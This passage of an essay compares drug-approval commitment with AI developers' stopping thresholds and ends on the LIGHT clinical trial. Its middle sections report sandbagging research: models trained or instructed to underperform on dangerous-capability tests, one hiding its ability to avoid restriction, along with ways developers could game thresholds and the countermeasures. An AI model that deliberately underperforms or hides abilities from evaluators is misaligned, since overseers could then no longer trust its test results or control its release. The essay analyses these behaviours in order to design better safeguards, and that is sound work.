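A small invented example, which ignores losses from delay, shows why. Approving a good drug is worth 1 to the evaluator, and approving a bad one is worth −4. If the drug is good with probability q, approving it is worth q − 4(1 − q), or 5q − 4, so the evaluator should never approve when q is below 0.80. Research starts at q = 0.50. An evaluator deciding afresh would wait until q reached 0.95, and that high standard would lead the company to give up if q fell to 0.40. With a standard of 0.90, the company would continue until q fell to 0.30. The chance that q reaches an upper level U before a lower level L is (0.50 − L)/(U − L).

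| Approval standard | Company gives up at | Chance of approval | Value of an approval | Expected gain to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 18% | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Each approval under the lenient standard is worth less, but the company tests for longer before giving up, and both the evaluator and the company end up better off. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides generally gain when the evaluator commits.

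But the evaluator will be tempted to break its promise. When q reaches 0.90, it can approve the drug and gain 0.50, or it can demand 0.95. If it demands 0.95, the company has a 91% chance of getting there before q falls to 0.40 and the company gives up, so the evaluator's expected gain is 0.68. A company that foresees this will treat the standard as 0.95 from the start, and the evaluator's expected gain drops back to 0.14.

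Commitment has limits in this model. If research is expensive enough, the company and the evaluator do better in total when the company can apply only once and the evaluator must accept or reject immediately. An evaluator that can ask for more evidence asks for too much, because it doesn't pay for it. When a company stands to earn so much from approval that it would keep testing unpromising drugs, a regulator that does count the cost of research may want to commit to a stricter standard than it would choose at the time of the decision.

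McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, lets the regulator commit to an approval threshold that can change with the evidence. Under the best rule, the threshold stays fixed until the evidence becomes so bad that the company would quit. The regulator then lowers it just enough to keep the company testing, and lowers it again each time the evidence reaches a new low. The regulator never raises the threshold, even if the results recover, and rejects the drug if the evidence falls to a set floor.

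In the invented example, suppose the regulator lowers the standard from 0.90 to 0.85 when q falls to 0.30, and the company then continues until q reaches 0.20. The drug then has a 15% chance of reaching the new standard, where approval is worth 0.25. The regulator's expected gain at the start rises from 0.17 to 0.19, but drugs approved after long and disappointing testing are more likely to be bad.

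The rule changes if the company knows more about its drug than the regulator does. The regulator can then offer a fast track with a low initial threshold to a company that claims to be confident. If the evidence falls to a set failure level, the threshold jumps. A company that exaggerates its confidence is more likely to reach that level, so it has less to gain from exaggerating.

McClellan finds that the basic falling threshold does not require a binding promise, because the same outcome can occur in equilibrium even if the regulator can reconsider. With private information, the regulator does have to commit. For example, taking a drug off the fast track hurts both the regulator and the company, so a regulator free to reconsider would be tempted to leave it on.

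McClellan cites Alzheimer's drugs as a real case of a falling threshold. After many failed trials, the FDA proposed in 2018 to drop one of its criteria for success, and the change encouraged companies to run more trials. But the FDA had not promised in advance to relax its standard after failures, so the case supports only part of McClellan's argument, that a lower bar can encourage research.

For AI, the case for leniency is weaker than the case for commitment. The regulator in these models relaxes its standard because the company might otherwise quit, and the drug and any further evidence would be lost. An AI developer that expects large revenue from a release is unlikely to quit testing early. It looks more like the eager drug company, with which a regulator that takes costs into account should be stricter. And where no outsider requires the tests, a developer can release its AI model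 without them.

Both models also assume that everyone sees the results as they arrive. This is plausible for trials that companies register in advance and regulators can check, but AI developers run many of their tests privately. Both models treat approval as final, whereas a developer can withdraw a system after releasing it. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) extends the earlier work to allow withdrawal after approval.

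### A crude rule against a decider under pressure

The evaluator in these models always understands its own interests. A simple calculation can include a person who knows the risk but overweights the reasons for continuing.

Suppose that continuing a training run is worth 10, but causes a loss of 100 with probability p. Across many such decisions, p is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Continuing is worth 10 − 100p on average, so stopping is right whenever p is above 0.10. Under pressure from investors and rivals, the decision-maker acts as though continuing were worth 30, and stops only when p is above 0.30. The decision-maker therefore continues wrongly when p is between 0.10 and 0.30, which is 40% of cases. Each of these mistakes loses 10 on average, so the average loss over all cases is 4.

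The alternative is a crude written rule that gives the wrong answer in a random share e of cases. If it wrongly stops the run when p is below 0.10, the company forgoes 5 on average. If it wrongly lets the run continue when p is above 0.10, the company loses 20 on average. A fifth of cases lie below 0.10 and four fifths above it, so the average loss per error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 17. The rule's average loss is therefore 17e, which is less than 4 when e is below about 24%.

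A real rule's errors are unlikely to be random, and the comparison then depends on where they fall.

| Who or what decides | Cases decided wrongly | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Person under pressure, stopping above 0.30 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Rule with random errors | 20% | 3.4 |
| Rule that stops above 0.20 instead of 0.10 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Rule that misses the most dangerous fifth of cases | 20% | 7.0 |

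A stopping rule with a misplaced threshold does little damage, because it errs in cases where stopping and continuing are almost equally good choices. A rule that misses the worst dangers is far more harmful, and it becomes worse than a person deciding under pressure once it misses about 11% of cases, because even that person stops when the risk is extreme.

The answer also depends heavily on the pressure to continue. If the decider overvalued continuing by 10 instead of 20, the average loss would fall from 4 to 1, and a rule with random errors would have to be wrong in fewer than 6% of cases to do better. But the calculation understates the decider's losses, because it assumes that he or she knows p exactly. Both the size of the pressure and the error rate of a typical AI threshold are guesses at present, so the calculation can help identify what to measure but can't establish whether a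 fixed rule or discretion is better.

### What a fixed rule gets wrong

A fixed rule's most serious errors come from dangers its writers did not foresee. Some early company policies referred to autonomous replication, in which a model spreads across the internet and pays for its own computing through fraud. Painter recalls that the initial policies did not cover the automation of AI research, which he now considers the more important turning point. If a model could speed up research enough, its developer could no longer be sure which other dangerous abilities the model might soon have. A company that did only what its first policy required would not have tested for research automation.

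People who write a stopping rule can also foresee the right danger but choose the wrong threshold. One indicator in OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research is its models improving five times as fast as before for several months. If "several" means six, the company would make two and a half years' worth of progress at the old rate before the indicator was met. Anthropic's corresponding threshold is a doubling of speed, so at least one of the two companies has probably set its threshold wrong. The aducanumab trials were stopped under an ordinary 20% threshold, but the decision was doubtful because the forecast behind it was wrong.

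Other thresholds start out reasonable but become less reliable over time. The amount of computing power used to train a model once gave a fair idea of its abilities, and anyone could count it. But the Frontier Model Forum explains that better algorithms may let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power than expected. It recommends using computing power only as a first filter to select models for closer examination.

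Tests of ability become outdated sooner, because a developer can cite a model's failure at certain tasks as evidence of safety only while the model still fails them. Painter describes research in which METR wrote AI research tasks meant to occupy an expert for eight hours. By early 2025, language models performed about as well on them as the human experts had after two hours. Painter expected models to master tasks of that length soon, and suggested that future triggers might have to depend on incident reports or on how much people use the models.

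### Halting at two months

A published critique of OpenAI's framework proposes a more concrete rule for AI research. Developers would halt when METR's time horizon reached two months, and an independent body would judge whether it had. A model with a two-month time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two months. That is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The critique describes the figure as somewhat arbitrary and possibly too permissive.

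The proposal replaces a vague phrase with a number and takes the judgement away from the company that wants to continue. But in June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

The choice greatly affects when the rule would apply. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, and the proposal assumes the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months.

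| METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | Doublings needed to reach 330 hours | Time until a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 11 hours | 4.9 | 17 months |
| 71 hours | 2.2 | 8 months |
| 270 hours | 0.3 | 1 month |

Anyone adopting the rule would also have to define "two months." If it means calendar time, about 1,460 hours, the wait is between 9 and 25 months.

Writing the scoring method into the rule would remove most of this uncertainty, but there is no obviously right method. If evaluators count every cheat as a failure, a very capable model can look weak because it took a shortcut on tasks it could have done honestly. If they count cheats as successes, they credit the model with abilities it may not have. Should they leave the choice until the results are in, a developer that wants to continue will argue for 11 hours. (A model that underperformed on purpose would lower the figure as well.)

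The measurement would also be difficult. A 330-hour task is about 40 times as long as the tasks METR designed to fill a working day, and evaluators would have to pay skilled people to spend two months on each one for comparison. They could extrapolate from shorter tasks instead, but then the halt would depend on a forecast. The proposal is still better than the clause it would replace, because people can at least see what they disagree about.

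### Escape clauses and amendments

An escape clause is the usual safeguard against a rule that might one day require something foolish. According to Painter, the original proposal for these company policies, which METR worked on, let a developer continue past its threshold if it believed that the risks from AI were already intolerably high and that stopping would make things worse. The developer would then have to notify the authorities, argue for government intervention, and make clear to its employees and the public that the danger was now real.

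A milder clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model without comparable protections. The company must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

After Painter's talk, an audience member objected that such a clause lets a company defect as soon as someone else does. The calculation above supports this worry. If the pressured decider can use the clause whenever continuing seems justified, they will use it in every case between 0.10 and 0.30, and the average loss will be 4 again, the same as with no rule. If an outside body refused half of those requests, the average loss would be 2.

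A company can use Painter's version without anyone's permission, but doing so is embarrassing because the company must tell the government that its industry has become intolerably dangerous. A company that only wants to ship a product will be reluctant to say that. OpenAI's version requires a much less alarming statement, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

Scheduled revision is a better answer to measures that stop working over time. A company could fix the dates on which it reviews its thresholds, and say in advance what happens if a test stops working between reviews, for example that it will treat the threshold as crossed. It could not then time a review to avoid halting a particular model. A commitment can include changes, as with McClellan's falling threshold, as long as the people making it say beforehand what will cause them.

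A company can also agree that any loosening of a rule will apply only to training runs that start later. Governments can do the same with patents, shortening protection for future inventions without cancelling existing patents. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 while Astra approached the Critical threshold. Under such a rule, the old halting clause would have continued to govern Astra, whatever the new text contained. Tightening a rule could still take effect at once, since the danger is that people will weaken a rule when it is about to restrict them.

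A run would need to be defined carefully. Otherwise, a developer could end one run and start a "new" one from the same model under the looser rule. To prevent this, training that continues from an existing model would have to stay under the rule that applied to that model.

The obvious objection to all of these devices is that they don't bind a company that can rewrite them. A company that can amend its thresholds can also amend its review dates and its amendment rule. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before the situation it feared had arisen. A law that fines companies for violating their own frameworks doesn't fully solve the problem, because a company can avoid the fine by amending its framework first.

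McClellan's reason for trusting the FDA to keep its word does not apply to AI developers. The agency judges many drugs, so if it broke a promise about one, companies would stop believing its promises about the rest. An AI developer might have to stop a hugely valuable model only once or twice, and the gain from breaking its rule could outweigh any later loss of trust. Companies would also notice and complain if the FDA broke a promise, whereas an AI developer makes its promises to the public, which rarely sees the test results.

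The objection holds for rules that a company can change quietly and alone. A published rule is somewhat stronger, since the company has to explain any change, as Anthropic did, and its employees can object. A rule that no one can loosen without outside consent is stronger still. Clinical trials have a modest version of this, because the sponsor and the monitoring committee both have to accept the charter before the results come in. Under the two-month proposal, an independent body would judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, but the developer could still move the threshold unless that body also had to approve the change.

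## Whether a model can be kept just below a fixed threshold

Even a threshold that nobody can loosen fails if a dangerous model scores below it. Suppose a developer has to stop when a model scores 60 or more on a test of dangerous ability. The developer then has good reason to want a 59. There are four main ways to get one, and people often run them together:

- Selection: the developer tests several versions of the model and keeps one that happened to score low.
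- Weak testing: the developer makes little effort to draw out what the model can do.
- Training to the test: training rewards low scores on the test, but the ability remains.
- Underperformance by the model: the model itself gives worse answers because a high score would have consequences.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, covers only training to the test and underperformance by the model. Selection and weak testing can happen in good faith. A developer might pick the lowest-scoring version because it looks safest, or test lightly because the release date is close.

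A developer can train a model to score below a threshold without intending to game the test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability with a shallow method may only hide it. The developer would then mistake the low score for evidence that the ability was gone.

A model can also score 59 without any cheating, because 59 accurately measures its ability. Any fault then lies in applying a fixed threshold to a risk that rises smoothly. A model at 59 is nearly as dangerous as one at 61, but the rule stops only the model at 61. As with the crude rule discussed earlier, errors this close to a well-placed threshold do little harm. A developer that stays below the threshold by actually removing the ability has done what the rule was meant to achieve. Adding safeguards in several steps, as OpenAI does at its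 High and Critical levels, makes the increase in safeguards at each threshold smaller.

### The arithmetic of selection

A test score has a standard error because evaluators can use only a limited number of tasks and a model's answers vary between attempts. If a model's true ability is one standard error above the threshold, the developer should stop, but a single test will put the model below the threshold 16% of the time.

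Suppose the developer tests ten versions with the same true ability, and the errors in their scores are independent. The chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or 82%. On average, the lowest of the ten scores is about 1.5 standard errors below the true ability. Repeated looks at trial data create a similar problem.

The usual remedy is a safety margin between the trigger and the level people believe is dangerous. The table shows how a margin affects the dangerous model and a harmless one whose true ability is one standard error below the threshold.

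| Trigger | Dangerous model passes one test | Best of 10 versions passes | Best of 100 versions passes | One test stops the harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 16% | 82% | almost 100% | 16% |
| One standard error lower | 2% | 21% | 90% | 50% |
| Two standard errors lower | 0.1% | 1% | 13% | 84% |

A margin of two standard errors almost eliminates the advantage of choosing among ten versions, but it also stops most harmless models that are close to the threshold. The right margin depends on how many versions the developer tested. A developer that saves copies of a model throughout training could easily have a hundred, so a rule with a margin should require the developer to record every version it tests.

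Evaluators have less burdensome ways to deal with selection. They can retest the chosen version on new tasks, where its earlier luck does not carry over and its chance of passing falls back to 16%. But the developer must not be allowed to submit another version each time one fails, or the selection starts again. Evaluators can also use four times as many independent tasks, which would halve the standard error and put the same model two standard errors above the threshold. The best of ten versions would then pass 21% of the time, without any margin.

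The 82% figure is probably too high for most real cases. Versions that take the same test share some luck, for instance if the tasks happen to suit none of them. If half the variance in the errors is common to all ten versions, the chance that at least one passes falls to about 54%. The versions may also differ in true ability. The lowest scorer is then probably somewhat weaker than the others, though by less than its score suggests.

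### How large a margin deliberate gaming requires

The arithmetic so far accounts only for luck. A developer that lowers a score on purpose requires a different analysis, which computer scientists call strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues. The paper treats the problem as a game in which one side publishes a rule for sorting people, and the people then change whatever the rule measures if they would gain more than they lose. The side that writes the rule does better if it anticipates this response.

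Suppose a model is dangerous at a score of 60, passing is worth 20 to its developer, and lowering the score takes away 2 of that value per point, through extra training and a less useful product. The developer will lower the score by up to 10 points to pass, so the trigger has to be at 50 to stop every dangerous model.

This margin burdens honest developers, because one with a harmless model at 55 must either stop or pay to lower the score too. The necessary margin also depends heavily on the cost of gaming. If each point cost only 0.5, the developer would be willing to lower the score by 40 points, and the trigger would have to be at 20. A margin therefore works well against luck and expensive manipulation but is nearly useless when a developer can lower scores cheaply.

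### Training a model to hit a chosen score

Someone who can train a model can fairly easily lower its score to a chosen level. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, trained small open models to perform more like a weaker model, to an adjustable degree. They set the adjustment using half of a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions. On the other half, the model's scores were within 1.9 percentage points of the targets on average.

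They also simply asked two leading commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to achieve a given share of their usual score. For the small model, the three targets in the table were 72%, 54% and 36%.

| Requested share of normal score | Claude Opus 5, asked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked | Small open model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% |
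| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | 55.9% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 35.6% |

The commercial models' scores hardly changed after the milder requests and fell too far after the stronger ones. When asked for still lower scores, both models scored 1.2%. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so they must have used knowledge of the right answers to choose wrong ones. Such a low score is strong evidence of deliberate failure, but anyone who knows about this check can avoid it by aiming for a higher score.

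These results suggest that precise control currently requires training, so it is more a tool for developers than for a model acting alone. But a model can get under a threshold without precise control. If the limit is 60%, a score of 22% passes just as 59% does, and the main benefit of precision is that the low score looks natural.

Gan and colleagues also compared the trained model's mistakes with those of a naturally weaker one. When both had about the same overall score, the trained model solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, and the weaker model only 15%. The trained model chose one answer letter too often. When it was pushed to its lowest scores, up to 97% of its new errors were choices of that letter. But people who sorted the reasoning errors into types found no difference between the two models, and on tasks that required software tools the errors were very similar.

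Gan and colleagues ran the training only once for each set-up, on models with at most 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The experiment shows that the method is feasible, but the same precision may not be possible with a much larger model.

### The auditing games

Evaluators have also tried to catch models that hide their ability. Taylor and colleagues report a game run mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team prepared five models, and another team had to work out which of them were underperforming. The first team had trained two of the five to imitate a much smaller model unless a hidden signal was present, so the underperformance did not arise spontaneously.

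The testers first spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different instructions and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that the only model fit for release was one called Cedar, which was hiding its ability on almost every task. The testers then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. They caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but reversed their correct verdict on the other underperformer.

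The makers had given some of the honest models odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. Another honest model was a weak model with extra layers that only made it look larger. The testers expected more of a model that size, found its mistakes suspicious, and put the probability that it was underperforming at 95%, though they may have exaggerated because the rules rewarded confident answers. In another case, an automated reviewer cited an honest model's score of 49.9% as possible evidence that it was aiming for the middle.

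By itself, a score just under a threshold is therefore poor evidence of cheating. The game had only five models and one team of testers, so it can't provide a reliable detection rate. It was also deliberately hard, since the makers could train the models to deceive the testers, though a dishonest developer could do the same.

### Models that underperform when the score has consequences

Experiments in which a model lowers its own score differ mainly in how much the researchers told it to do. Van der Weij and colleagues did early work on this in 2024. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the 2024 experiments, in which the researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it answered the same questions correctly under other instructions. Taylor and colleagues cite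 the same work as evidence that models can adjust their performance to resemble less capable systems.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave less direct instructions in an experiment from the same year. The researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, along with information that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The researchers had not told it to answer wrongly, but they had supplied both the goal and the reason to underperform.

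Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) tested a score ceiling more directly in *Propensities Please*. They gave an open model, Kimi K2.6, ordinary data analysis questions but described them as a test of dangerous ability. They told the model that it had already reached the highest permitted score and that one more correct answer would lead to the removal of some of its abilities. They also gave it a goal that this removal would frustrate, and instructed it to stay below the dangerous level on such tests without revealing that it was doing so.

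Kimi deliberately gave wrong answers to 43% of the questions that it had answered correctly without the warning. In about half the attempts, its reasoning included doubts that the test was genuine, and in those attempts it usually answered correctly. After the researchers trained it on invented documents that presented the test and its consequences as real, the rate of deliberate wrong answers rose to 96%. Without the warning, it never failed the same kinds of question on purpose, before or after the training. Across six variations of the set-up, the rate rose less, from 47% to 86% overall.

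So the model was instructed to underperform, and the training changed how far it acted as though the consequences were real. This matters for evaluators because a model that doubts a test's consequences may perform normally in an experiment but hold back when a threshold really applies. However, the model was told in the description on every question that it had reached the ceiling. It never had to count its correct answers, so the experiment did not test whether a model can keep its score just under a limit.

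Haroen and colleagues had first looked for models that would hide their behaviour without such instructions. They put 13 open reasoning models in simple tests where each faced a threat, such as restriction or decommissioning, and could avoid it by misbehaving. None reliably behaved well just because it was being observed. Some refused to misbehave out of honesty, and others misbehaved while acknowledging that they were in a test. The tests had no score ceiling, so they are only indirect evidence about sandbagging.

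### Is it only following instructions?

Summerfield and colleagues, who also work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and interpreted them generously. The psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

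Their criticism of the sandbagging experiments is similar. If researchers tell a model to answer wrongly and it does, they may have learned only that models follow instructions, which is much less alarming. Summerfield and colleagues ask for proper control conditions and a clear separation between capability (what a model can do) and propensity (what it tends to do). They also object to describing models as though they had human intentions.

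Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, reports a mixed reception for the paper but finds its main recommendations hard to dispute. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, extends the criticism to technical methods, noting that even similar set-ups for detecting deception have given inconsistent results. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that the experiments are unrealistic and often lack hypotheses, but argues that they still appear to point to concerning behaviour.

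Defenders of the experiments can also reply that one demonstration proves an ability if chance can't explain it. Summerfield and colleagues anticipate a version of this reply, and answer that a model that can scheme but has no tendency to is a much smaller risk, because people can tell an obedient model what to do.

That answer is less reassuring for a stopping rule, because the person giving the instructions may be the developer, who wants the model to pass. An obedient model that can hide its ability on request is what a dishonest developer would need. The criticism therefore hardly affects the evidence on training to the test, but it seriously weakens the evidence that models will underperform on their own initiative. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) similarly distinguishes underperformance that developers induce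 to study it from underperformance that emerges from what a model has learned. The experiments by van der Weij, Taylor and Haroen and their colleagues all induced it, and Apollo's is at best a borderline case.

None of these studies examined whether a developer has tuned a released model to stay under its own threshold, so the lack of examples doesn't show that it hasn't happened. To rule it out for a particular model, an outsider would need to know how many versions the developer tested, what the training rewarded, and how hard the developer tried to draw out the ability. In one case, OpenAI declared that its model Astra had crossed a threshold, despite having reason to prefer a lower result.

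### Undisclosed tests

If an outside body keeps the test to itself and reports only on the version the developer means to use, the developer cannot choose the version with the luckiest score. In the earlier example, this cuts the dangerous model's chance of passing from 82% to 16%.

Secrecy helps less against deliberate training. Gan and colleagues' model came close to its targets on questions it had never seen because they were of the same kind as those used for the adjustment, so more questions of that kind would not have exposed the adjustment. But when the researchers applied the same adjustment to two other public tests, the model overshot the requested level by 17.4 points on one and 11.1 on the other. Testers should therefore keep the type of task secret as well as the questions. Two tests are limited evidence, however, and a developer who knew about them could have adjusted the model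 for each.

Cedar is more worrying because it underperformed on most of the testers' tasks even though its makers never trained it on them. Testers can use an undisclosed test to thwart a developer that has trained a model to fail particular tasks, but probably not one that has trained it to be worse at nearly everything. A model may also recognise a test that its developer has never seen.

A secret test also becomes less secret with use, because the developer learns something about it from each result it sees. The outside body would therefore have to replace its tasks regularly.

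### Randomized thresholds

A developer can't aim just below a threshold it doesn't know. In the earlier example of gaming, an outside body could pick the trigger at random between 50 and 60, with every value equally likely. Each point taken off a score in that range would raise the chance of passing by 10 percentage points. Since passing is worth 20, that increase is worth 2, the same as the cost of removing the point. If the model scored above 60, the developer would also have to pay to bring the score down to 60, which wouldn't raise the chance of passing, so gaming would lose money.

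A fixed trigger at 50 deters gaming by dangerous models as well as the random trigger does, but it stops every harmless model between 50 and 60. The random trigger lets an honest model at 55 pass half the time. This is an improvement, although two equally harmless models can get different decisions.

The outside body must draw the number only once for each model. A dangerous model trained to score 59 has a 10% chance of passing on one draw, but a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten draws. The public also needs some assurance that nobody picked the number after seeing the score. The body could deposit the number in sealed form before the test and publish it afterwards.

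How well a randomized trigger works, like a margin, depends on how hard it is to lower the score. If Gan and colleagues' method worked as easily on large models, the developer could lower the score to 49 and pass every time. Randomizing the trigger makes it risky to score just below the line, but has no effect on a model that scores far below it.

### Fine-tuning to draw out hidden ability

The most promising method in the auditing game was to train a model briefly on one correct example of the task. This restored Cedar's hidden ability on every task the testers tried, and it scored higher than when its makers unlocked it themselves. The testers ran out of time to try the method on the other underperformer's hacking tasks, but an analysis after the game showed that it would have raised the score there by about 35 points.

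The same training sometimes improved honest models too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the testers still wrongly believed that it was hiding something. The method is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its ability. This matters much less for a stopping rule, which depends on what the model can do, whatever the reason for its first score. If training on a single example adds 10 points, the original test was too weak, and anyone who obtains the model could probably make the same improvement.

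The method can also overestimate a model's ability. The hacking score rose by about 35 points although the model had been hiding only 13, so some of the increase may have been new learning. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate when checking a threshold, but a developer will reasonably object if evaluators count abilities that the model acquired during the test.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that models with a trained-in signal may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without having been trained to. Training on one task did not reliably reveal what a model was hiding on another. The training also requires a correct example. In the game, a stronger model supplied it, but there may be no stronger model when testing the most capable one in the world, so a person would have to write the example. Outside evaluators also need permission to train the model, which Haroen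 and colleagues recommend that developers grant.

Researchers have tried to restore hidden ability by intervening inside the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports success in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%, on three small models that researchers had made to underperform. It is less clear whether the method would work on a model whose underperformance arose another way.

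Adding random noise to a model might also help show whether it is concealing an ability or lacks it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues from theory that enough noise should disrupt the concealment before it disrupts the ability, so a concealing model's score would jump while a weak model's would not. Taylor and colleagues tried this on their models after the auditing game, but the results were ambiguous, and some honest models also improved.

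### Several unrelated measures

A rule can also require a model to pass more than one test. Suppose there are three tests with independent errors, and the dangerous model is one standard error over the threshold on each. A single version passes all three 0.4% of the time, and at least one of ten versions does so 4% of the time. A harmless model one standard error below each threshold passes all three 60% of the time. With a single test and a margin of one standard error, at least one of ten dangerous versions passes 21% of the time, and the harmless model passes only half the time.

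The improvement depends on the errors being independent. Three sets of similar multiple-choice questions would mostly repeat the same measurement, and training to lower one score would lower the others. Tests of different kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing programs and operating software, are better. Evaluators can also compare a model's success on easy and hard tasks. On reasoning tasks, this comparison would have distinguished Gan and colleagues' model from a naturally weak one.

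The most useful addition is a measure that the developer would lose money by lowering. A company that sells a model for programming wants it to program well. If the model is excellent at finding faults in customers' software but mediocre at finding them in a security test, evaluators have a reason to investigate, though not proof that the test score was deliberately lowered. A developer could try to avoid this comparison by weakening the model in every test and restoring its full ability for customers. But thousands of customers would then be using abilities that the tests had missed, and evaluators could buy access and check for themselves.

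## How the people who decide can be influenced

Suppose a model does excellent security work for customers but scores poorly on a security test. People have to decide whether the discrepancy justifies a stop, and a developer that wants to continue can try to influence them instead of the score. The developer may choose and pay the people who decide, select the evidence they see, talk to them between meetings, or ignore their advice. It can also argue its case to them, and the AI system under review may make some of the arguments.

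### Who appoints and pays a monitoring committee

The sponsor of a clinical trial usually helps choose the committee that will judge its drug, so the safeguards restrict whom it may choose. In draft guidance, the FDA asks sponsors to screen candidates for intellectual conflicts as well as financial interests in the outcome, including ties to a direct competitor. The FDA considers doctors with strong public views on whether the drug works unsuitable in most cases, because they may not be able to judge the results fairly.

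Letting the sponsor screen candidates is a weakness, because it has a strong reason to reject a known critic of its drug and much less reason to reject someone who quietly hopes the drug will succeed. The committee's charter helps a little. It should give the criteria for choosing members and a procedure for candidates who already serve on committees for related or competing products. It should also explain how a member can be removed and how the FDA will learn the reasons, so that a sponsor that follows the guidance can't quietly dismiss someone who asks awkward questions.

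A specialist who has passed screening and owns no shares may still hope to sit on more committees, which is a reason to stay on good terms with sponsors.

### What the committee sees and hears

Committee members mostly see the data as the statistician presents them. According to the FDA, a trial is safest when that statistician is independent of both the sponsor and the committee and takes no part in discussions about changing the design. But an independent statistician may know the trial less well and could miss an error that the sponsor's own statistician would spot immediately. The FDA therefore also wants the statistician to know the trial in detail and have plenty of time with the data. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, notes that specialists largely agree that certain trials need monitoring but still disagree about some of the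 methods.

Closed sessions keep the sponsor's staff out of the room while the members discuss the comparison, and written agreements require the members to keep it confidential. These measures can't prevent a private conversation over dinner at a conference, so trials also rely on professional norms. *Don't Mess with the DSMB*, a New England Journal of Medicine editorial (Drazen and Wood, 2010), calls it "very bad, even self-destructive, behavior" for people involved in a study to approach board members about trial matters.

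The FDA describes a tension between making a trial's monitoring committee as independent as possible and keeping it well informed. The researchers who know most about a disease have usually worked with some of the people who sponsor or run trials of it. Excluding all these researchers could leave a committee that is independent but slow to recognise a rare side effect. The sponsor's staff and the investigators also know things about the trial that the committee needs to hear.

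The FDA allows contact but defines it narrowly, specifying which data these people may see, which sessions they may attend, what they may discuss and in what role. This is a sensible compromise, though it is easier to enforce for data than for opinions. An investigator in an open session can make it clear that everyone is counting on the drug without revealing any results.

A sponsor can reject the committee's recommendation, but the FDA asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation, even when the side effects that prompted it were not serious.

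### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial shows how much damage a sponsor can do by disclosing interim results, even if it never pressures the monitoring committee. The trial tested whether Contrave, a weight-loss drug that combines naltrexone and bupropion, was safe for the heart. About 8,900 overweight or obese patients took either the drug or a placebo. An interim analysis, done after a quarter of the planned cardiovascular events had occurred, ruled out a doubling of the risk, and the FDA then approved Contrave in 2014. Orexigen, the sponsor, had access to that analysis under an agreement that restricted who could see it.

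The FDA found that Orexigen had shown the interim results to many people inside the company and to outside business partners. According to Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study*, the agency had lost so much confidence in the trial that it wanted a new one to determine whether the drug raised the risk by as much as 40%. In March 2015 Orexigen published the interim results in a patent and securities filing, without permission from the trial's academic leaders. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* reports that the company claimed the drug benefited the heart, citing a 41% reduction in risk.

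The evidence for that claim was weak. The counts below come from *Pharmacologic Treatment of Obesity in adults and its impact on comorbidities*, a Brazilian position statement. The middle row is the difference between the other two.

| Patients with a cardiovascular event | Placebo | Contrave |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the planned events | 59 | 35 |
| Second quarter | 43 | 55 |
| Total at the halfway point | 102 | 90 |

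A split of 59 to 35 is about 2.5 standard errors from an even one. An O'Brien-Fleming type of spending function would require 3.9 standard errors to stop the trial for benefit when a quarter of the information has been collected. In the next quarter, more events occurred on the drug than on placebo, although that difference could easily be chance as well.

In May 2015 the trial's executive steering committee recommended ending it, and Orexigen and its partner Takeda agreed. Medthority's *LIGHT study of CV risk in obese patients is terminated early* (2015) included the companies' statement that the decision was not based on a finding of superiority or harm. Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who chaired the committee, told TCTMD that the members had not wanted to stop but that the disclosure left them no choice. Patients and doctors who believe that a drug protects the heart may behave differently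 for the rest of a trial, and nobody can correct for that afterwards. Cleveland Clinic (2016), which directed the trial, reported that the drug's cardiovascular safety remained uncertain.

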